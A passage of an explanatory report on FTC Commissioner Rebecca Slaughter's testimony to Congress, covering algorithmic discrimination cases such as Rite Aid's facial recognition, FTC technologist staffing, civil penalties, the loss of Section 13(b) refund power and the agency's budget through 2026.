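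The FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the most relevant to discrimination. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system often matched the wrong people, and false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. The FTC charged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent this harm. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms it had developed from them.

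Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it obtained the data, but the order for Rite Aid to delete its algorithms rested largely on the system's effects on customers. The FTC would need the Rite Aid reasoning against Quickbridge, whose applicants gave their ZIP codes willingly. Deletion alone would not be enough, because Quickbridge could train a new model on the same lawful data, and that model could use the same proxy or another one. An order would also have to require testing, as Rite Aid's did for any similar system in future.

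The limits of the remedy are still unclear, because companies have mostly accepted it in settlements and judges have rarely had to rule on it. Deleting a model is easy to defend when a company built it entirely from stolen photos, but much harder when only a thousand of the billion records used to train it were unlawful.

### An economist on every case

To enforce the law against algorithmic discrimination, the FTC needs people who can examine a model. In May 2019 it had five technologists. When Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked how they helped the agency's lawyers, Slaughter told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that technologists explain the products under investigation and can notice violations a lawyer might miss. She said it was difficult to think of a privacy or competition case that did not involve technology.

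When Luján asked the five commissioners whether more technologists would help, they all agreed. Slaughter compared technologists with economists, saying, "We put an economist on every case that we consider". The FTC has a whole bureau of economists and assigns them without waiting for a lawyer to decide that a case raises an economic question. Its five technologists could not cover every case, especially as Simons said that they also did research and trained the lawyers.

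Phillips preferred to spend some of the money on outside experts. He argued that a permanent employee may know only one area of technology, whereas the FTC could hire an expert for each case who knows the product in question. Luján replied that such experts must not have conflicts of interest, and Phillips agreed.

Phillips is right about specialized evidence. An expert on facial recognition may know little about credit scoring, and the FTC can't employ someone for every subject. But it can hire an expert only after someone has spotted a possible violation, which was Slaughter's point. Simons also said the agency's own technologists find the outside experts. The FTC therefore needs enough permanent staff to make Phillips's method of hiring outside experts work well.

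Luján also asked Simons why he had not appointed a chief technologist, as earlier chairs had. Simons said the post had no staff and no direct connection to the bureaus that bring cases. He had moved the position to a new technology task force in the Bureau of Competition. His criticism of a lone adviser is fair, and it is also a reason to create a proper office. When McNerney asked about hiring technologists to work specifically on bias, Simons said the FTC had no plan to do so without more money.

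McNerney wrote a bill to create an office of technologists, one of the 16 bills before the subcommittee in July 2021. Slaughter, who testified remotely, had left the hearing by the time he asked about it. Khan said she had just appointed a chief technologist and would hire more staff. David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and former FTC bureau director, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he had hired the agency's first technologists in 2009. He warned that keeping them was also a problem because technology companies compete so hard for them, and suggested a separate pay scale. Sally Greenberg of the National Consumers League thought some people would accept less money for the chance to take on those companies.

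The bill did not become law, but the FTC created its own Office of Technology in February 2023, under Stephanie Nguyen. Its staff advise on investigations and policy across the agency, which is close to what Slaughter had described to Luján. Because Congress did not establish the office, a later chair can shrink or close it without new legislation. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair in January 2025, kept it that year and appointed Jake Denton to lead it. Denton had previously researched technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

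### Whether discrimination is "unfair"

Critics of Slaughter's approach object that Congress did not write Section 5 to deal with discrimination. When Congress bans discrimination, it usually says which groups it protects, which businesses must comply and what defences they have. Section 5 contains none of this. The FTC Act also bars the FTC from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, so the agency can't rely mainly on civil rights laws to make that finding.

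In October 2022 the FTC accused Passport, a group of car dealerships, of charging Black and Latino customers more. It alleged a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and, separately, an unfair practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Slaughter supported both charges, but her fellow commissioner Christine Wilson objected to the second. In September 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had also treated discrimination as an unfair practice, under a law that defines unfairness in almost the same words. The judge held that the agency needed clear authorization from Congress for such a broad power. The ruling does not bind the FTC, but any company the FTC accused of unfair discrimination would cite it.

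Slaughter's side has a good reply. The unfairness test is about injury, and nothing in it exempts an injury because the victims belong to a protected group. This reply is strongest in a case like Rite Aid's, where the system made mistakes about people and the company failed to check. It is weaker against Quickbridge, whose predictions may be accurate on average. There the FTC would have to decide how large a racial gap is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy, which is the kind of judgment Simons and Phillips wanted Congress to make.

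The government has since moved away from her position. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows, and told the FTC's chair, among others, to review pending cases that depended on it. That November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its ECOA rules. Without disparate impact, Quickbridge would be liable only if someone could show that it meant to discriminate.

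A further order in December 2025 sought to use Section 5 against state laws on AI bias. Trump criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination because he said it might force AI models to give false results. He directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. On this view, a state that made Quickbridge narrow its racial gap could be making it misreport the risk of default. This holds only if the model's original output was true, and the hospital software, for example, was wrong about who was ill even though it predicted patients' costs fairly accurately.

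## Refunds, civil penalties and staff

Even when the FTC proves its case, a company has little to fear unless it has to pay. Slaughter repeatedly asked Congress for stronger civil penalties, a secure power to obtain refunds, and enough staff to pursue both.

### Penalties and the TikTok settlement

In May 2019, after members of a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee spoke of fines the FTC could levy, Slaughter told them that the agency, unlike some European regulators, cannot fine anybody. If a company breaks a rule or an order, the FTC can ask a court for a civil penalty, or the company may agree to pay one to avoid a trial. Phillips later told the Senate Commerce Committee about two other routes to penalties: Congress can attach them to a particular law, and the FTC can formally notify a company that the agency has already found a practice illegal. For most first offences under Section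 5, none of these routes is available.

Musical.ly, now TikTok, was an exception because its case fell under COPPA. Kathy Castor thought its $5.7 million settlement was far too small. She said the app had let people nearby see where children were, made accounts hard to close and kept profiles after users had closed them. Investors valued its Chinese owner, ByteDance, at $75 billion, so the penalty was 0.0076 percent of ByteDance's value, equivalent to about $15 for a family with $200,000.

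A company's value is an odd measure for a penalty, though, and ByteDance had bought Musical.ly only in late 2017. Deterrence depends on what a company gains by breaking the law and on its chance of getting caught. If a violation earns $1 million and the FTC catches one offender in five, any penalty below $5 million leaves the violation profitable on average. Castor's fraction shows that ByteDance could easily afford the penalty, but not whether the violation was profitable. Her suspicion that the penalty was too low gained support in August 2024, when the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance, alleging that they had kept violating COPPA and had also broken the 2019 order.

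The law allowed a larger penalty than the $5.7 million in the Musical.ly settlement. In early 2019 a court could impose up to $42,530 for each violation of COPPA, so 135 violations would have been enough to reach that amount, and Musical.ly had 65 million American accounts. The commissioners, including Slaughter, chose to settle for less than they could have sought. She and Chopra added a joint statement saying that executives who make the decisions at big companies should be held accountable for them. Wider penalty powers would therefore help only as far as commissioners were willing to use them.

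Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, worried more about small companies. He cited LabMD, a medical laboratory that closed during a long dispute with the FTC over data security, and argued that an order that would barely affect Facebook can force a small business to close. Simons told Jerry McNerney at the same hearing that the agency can already adjust penalties to a company's size. That helps with penalties, but LabMD's problem was the order and the cost of fighting it.

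### Her requests in April 2021

As acting chair, Slaughter asked the Senate for broader civil penalties, a consumer redress fund and authority for the FTC to litigate penalty cases independently. The FTC normally has to offer these cases to the Justice Department first and wait up to 45 days for an answer. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, a president can direct both agencies, so letting the FTC litigate these cases itself would now save time but add little independence.

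Slaughter did not describe the redress fund, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already has one. The bureau puts the penalties it collects into the fund and uses the money to compensate victims when the company that harmed them cannot pay. The FTC's penalties go to the Treasury, so the families whose children used Musical.ly received none of the $5.7 million penalty. In July 2021 the House subcommittee considered bills by Castor and Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's chair, that would have widened the FTC's penalty powers and let it litigate penalty cases on its own. Neither became law.

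Slaughter cited the COVID-19 Consumer Protection Act as evidence that the FTC would use new powers well. The Act, passed in December 2020, allowed penalties for certain deceptive claims about the virus, and within four months the FTC had brought its first case under it, over the marketing of vitamin D and zinc products. Phillips voted for that case and supported the new power, which fits his view that penalties are appropriate when the law clearly prohibits the conduct.

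This example shows that the FTC can move quickly when the facts are simple, but it has been slower to use other powers. In 2016 Congress outlawed the use of software to buy up tickets, and the FTC first enforced the ban in early 2021. Chopra complained to the House in 2019 that the agency had gone 25 years without using its power to activate penalties for false "Made in USA" labels. The commission adopted a rule on those labels in July 2021, with Slaughter's support.

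### The loss of Section 13(b)

The FTC's power to obtain refunds was in more immediate danger. In May 2019 Simons told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that recent court decisions on Section 13(b) would "basically destroy our fraud program" if they applied nationwide. In late 2020 all five commissioners, from both parties, wrote to Congress asking it to fix Section 13(b) quickly.

On 20 April 2021, with a Supreme Court decision pending, Slaughter told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FTC had refunded $11.2 billion to consumers through Section 13(b) cases in five years. She urged the senators not to wait for the ruling. Courts in some parts of the country had already barred refunds, and defendants elsewhere were refusing to negotiate until they knew the outcome. She also warned that, in a second line of cases, companies were challenging the FTC's power to get injunctions.

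Volkswagen probably accounts for most of the $11.2 billion. By July 2020 it had repaid more than $9.5 billion to American drivers who had bought diesel cars it sold as clean. The total averages over $2.2 billion a year, but Slaughter later reported refunds of only $373 million for 2019 and $483 million for 2020, so hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake in a normal year.

Two days after her warning, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about AMG Capital Management, one of a group of payday lenders that had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. A judge had ordered the group's owner, Scott Tucker, and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. As Orrick's *FTC asks Congress to restore redress authority* (2021) reports, the justices held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize "equitable monetary relief such as restitution or disgorgement". Restitution gives customers back what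 they lost, and disgorgement takes away what the company gained. Justice Breyer reasoned that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, while Congress had allowed refunds in Section 19 of the act, under conditions that the FTC was avoiding.

The US Chamber of Commerce had made much the same argument in a letter to the Senate committee on the morning of Slaughter's testimony. Slaughter had only skimmed the letter when Roger Wicker asked about it, but she said she strongly disagreed with several of its readings of the law. After the ruling, she said the Court had "ruled in favor of scam artists and dishonest corporations". Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, objected to this at the House hearing on 27 April, saying that scholars of all persuasions could accept the decision as correct law, whatever they thought of the policy, according to the House transcript. Armstrong was right to separate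 law from policy, but this doesn't weaken Slaughter's request, because Congress could change the law.

At that hearing, Slaughter asked the subcommittee to restore the lost power. A bill by Tony Cárdenas, a California Democrat, would have explicitly written it into Section 13(b), according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Acting Chairwoman Rebecca Slaughter gives testimony to House Commerce Committee* (2021). The law firm Kelley Drye's *Congressional Democrats Sound the Alarm* reports that Frank Pallone called the situation an emergency, while Republicans sympathized but wanted "guardrails".

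### Why Section 19 is weaker

If a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency can sue for refunds under Section 19 straight away. If no rule covers the conduct, the FTC must first win a case in its in-house court and wait for any appeals to finish. It must then bring a second case in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It must start the process within three years of the violation, and it cannot use Section 19 in competition cases.

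Schakowsky pointed out that the money is often long gone by the time such a case ends. Under Section 13(b), by contrast, the FTC could ask a judge to freeze a scammer's accounts at the outset and later give the money to the victims. The requirement of dishonesty also means that the FTC could prove its case and still obtain no refunds, because a company that carelessly exposes its customers' data may have acted unfairly without being dishonest. Phillips favoured limits on refunds but also told the senators that refunds should not be confined to fraud.

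### How much a company should pay back

The argument over guardrails was mostly about legitimate companies that sell real products. Suppose Nightlog, the invented sleep app, has 100,000 customers who each pay $40, and it breaks its privacy promise by selling their heart-rate data to a broker for $3 million. The customers get the sleep reports they wanted, but they would have paid only $30 if they had known about the sale.

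Courts in Section 13(b) cases usually started from everything customers had paid, here $4 million. Phillips wanted refunds to match what customers had lost, here $10 each, or $1 million in total. He gave the example of a hotel with poor data security, whose guests had still slept in their rooms. Disgorgement would take the $3 million that Nightlog earned from the broker. Phillips feared that the FTC would use disgorgement to punish companies whose customers had lost little, while Chopra thought a company should at least forfeit what it gained by breaking the law.

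Phillips is right that $4 million is too much in a case like this. But if Nightlog pays only $1 million, it keeps $2 million of the proceeds, and other apps will see that breaking a promise can be profitable. Taking the full $3 million would barely punish the company, because it would be left roughly where it would have been had it kept its promise.

Wilson's proposals were more precise. She suggested setting a time limit on claims, establishing criteria for seeking disgorgement in competition cases, and telling courts to subtract the value customers had kept. She also wanted the FTC to be able to pursue companies that had already stopped the offending conduct. Her limits would have reduced fraud victims' refunds only slightly, because someone who bought a worthless cure could still recover the full price. Democrats could have accepted most of these limits without giving up what Slaughter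 most wanted.

The House passed Cárdenas's bill on 20 July 2021 by 221 votes to 205. A week later Cathy McMorris Rodgers complained to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that Democrats had kept a compromise amendment by Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, from reaching the floor despite bipartisan support in committee. She also regretted that the House had not combined the bill with a national privacy standard, as Wicker had proposed in the Senate. Slaughter thanked the committee for passing the bill. But the Senate never passed it. The chamber was evenly divided, so supporters needed at least ten Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

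Lina Khan said at the same House hearing that the ruling had put over $2 billion at risk in pending cases. In April 2023 Slaughter "implored" the subcommittee to keep trying. She said the FTC was using Section 19, exploring new rules and working with states that could still obtain refunds, but that this was not enough. In July 2024 she told members that wrongdoers too often kept the money and put the value of a fix at eight figures a year (at least $10 million but less than $100 million).

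No fix appears to have become law by late 2026. The FTC can still win large refunds where a specific law or rule applies. In September 2025, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty over the way it signed people up for Prime. The FTC had sued under a 2010 law on online subscriptions, and violating that law is treated as violating an FTC rule. Victims of deception that no such law or rule covers are much worse off.

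### Five dollars for every dollar

In May 2019 Slaughter called the FTC a good return on investment. Its fiscal 2018 budget was $306 million and its actions returned over $1.6 billion to consumers, so for every taxpayer dollar, she said, "staff returned five". In 2024 she gave Congress refund figures for later years.

| Year | FTC budget ($ million) | Refunds ($ million) | Refunds per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
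| 2018 | 306 | over 1,600 | 5.2 |
| 2019 | 310 | 373 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 331 | 483 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 351 | 472 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 377 | 393 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 430 | 324 | 0.8 |

The 2018 figure probably includes refunds that companies such as Volkswagen paid directly, and the later ones may not, so the fall partly reflects a difference in what was counted. The loss of Section 13(b) explains some of the rest. But a member of Congress who had accepted the argument in 2019 would have had to treat the 2023 results as a reason to cut the agency. That would be a mistake, because blocking a harmful merger or stopping a scam early produces no refunds, as Slaughter pointed out in 2024.

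Taxpayers also supplied only part of the budget. For fiscal 2020 the FTC expected $151 million of its $312 million to come from fees for merger filings and the Do Not Call registry, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission"* (2019). The larger problem is that Congress cannot tell from an average what one more employee would achieve. A new lawyer is unlikely to find another case as large as Volkswagen, and might instead take on a small fraud that the agency would otherwise have ignored, or spend the year on a case that returns no money.

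### What more staff would do

Slaughter's written statement for that hearing also contained a confusing estimate. She wrote that with an extra $50 million a year the FTC could hire about 160 people, "and another $75 million would let us hire 260 more staff". The sums were alternatives, but her wording implies 420 people for $125 million. Pallone and Schakowsky had asked about $50 million, $75 million and $100 million in separate questions, reproduced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *EC leaders want to know how FTC could boost privacy data security*. Simons replied that these sums would pay for 160, 260 and 360 people respectively, according to The Hill's *FTC says it only has 40 employees overseeing privacy and data security*. In her spoken remarks Slaughter correctly said "50 or 75 or 100 million dollars".

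The estimates are plausible. Each new hire would have cost between $278,000 and $313,000. In testimony to Senate appropriators that month, the FTC (2019) gave its budget as $309.7 million for 1,140 full-time posts, or about $272,000 per post, including offices, computers and expert witnesses.

Simons also wrote that the FTC's 40 privacy and data security employees had averaged about 20 cases a year. At that rate, a hundred more lawyers would bring 50 more cases a year, but some would have other work. Schakowsky was concerned that the agency did not make companies under privacy orders submit their later compliance assessments. Slaughter wanted new staff partly to monitor such orders. Monitoring is a better argument for hiring than refunds per dollar, because the FTC was doing it badly.

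Slaughter often noted that the FTC had about 50 percent more employees at the start of the Reagan administration, but that comparison is of little use to Congress without knowing how the work has changed. Her evidence on mergers was stronger. In April 2021 she told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FTC had been receiving twice as many merger filings a year as a decade earlier, with the same number of staff. Over 300 arrived that March alone. Because the law sets deadlines for reviewing mergers, the agency has to assign people to read the filings when they surge, even if that takes them off other work.

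### The comparison with Britain

In 2023 Slaughter compared the roughly 50 people in the FTC's privacy division with nearly 1,000 at the UK Information Commissioner's Office. She said Britain had about twenty times the staff for a fifth of the population. Simons had made a similar comparison in 2019, citing 40 FTC employees against 500 in the UK and 110 in Ireland, but he acknowledged that the regulators had "somewhat different mandates".

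The British office answers complaints from individuals, supervises how police forces and hospitals handle data, and enforces the freedom of information law. In the United States, state attorneys general and the federal health department do some of the work on privacy. But even if only a fifth of the British staff did work comparable to the FTC's privacy work, that would be about 200 people, four times as many as the FTC has, for a much smaller country.

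Some of this gap reflects the lack of an American privacy law. Britain's regulator has far more rules to enforce, so hiring alone would not close the gap. The FTC's own priorities also contribute to it. The agency's budget rose by nearly 40 percent between 2019 and 2023, while its privacy staff grew only from 40 to about 50, if the two counts cover the same jobs.

### The budget from 2023 to 2026

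For fiscal 2024 the FTC requested $590 million, $160 million more than it had. Slaughter opened her April 2023 testimony by thanking Congress for the previous increase and then asked for more. Republicans on the subcommittee accused Khan's FTC of exceeding its authority, particularly with sweeping new rules, and argued that it should return to its basic work before growing further. Both Republican seats on the commission were empty by then, so no commissioner from their party could vouch for the request. Congress gave the FTC about $426 million, slightly less than the year before.

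When Slaughter testified in July 2024, the House Appropriations Committee had just voted to cut the FTC's funding by nine percent, or $37 million. She told the subcommittee that the agency would have to furlough large numbers of staff and let some harmful mergers go unchallenged. She said even a one percent increase would hurt because Congress had raised federal pay by 5.2 percent without providing the money. Congress did not pass the cut, and in March 2025 it kept the agency's budget roughly level.

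The agency's own leadership cut staff after Trump took office. Andrew Ferguson told House appropriators in May 2025 that the FTC had shrunk from about 1,300 employees to about 1,200, and that he aimed for 1,100. That target is about 40 fewer than the FTC had when Slaughter told Congress what it could do with 160 more employees. For fiscal 2026 he requested $383.6 million, which is close to the FTC's 2019 budget after adjusting for inflation.
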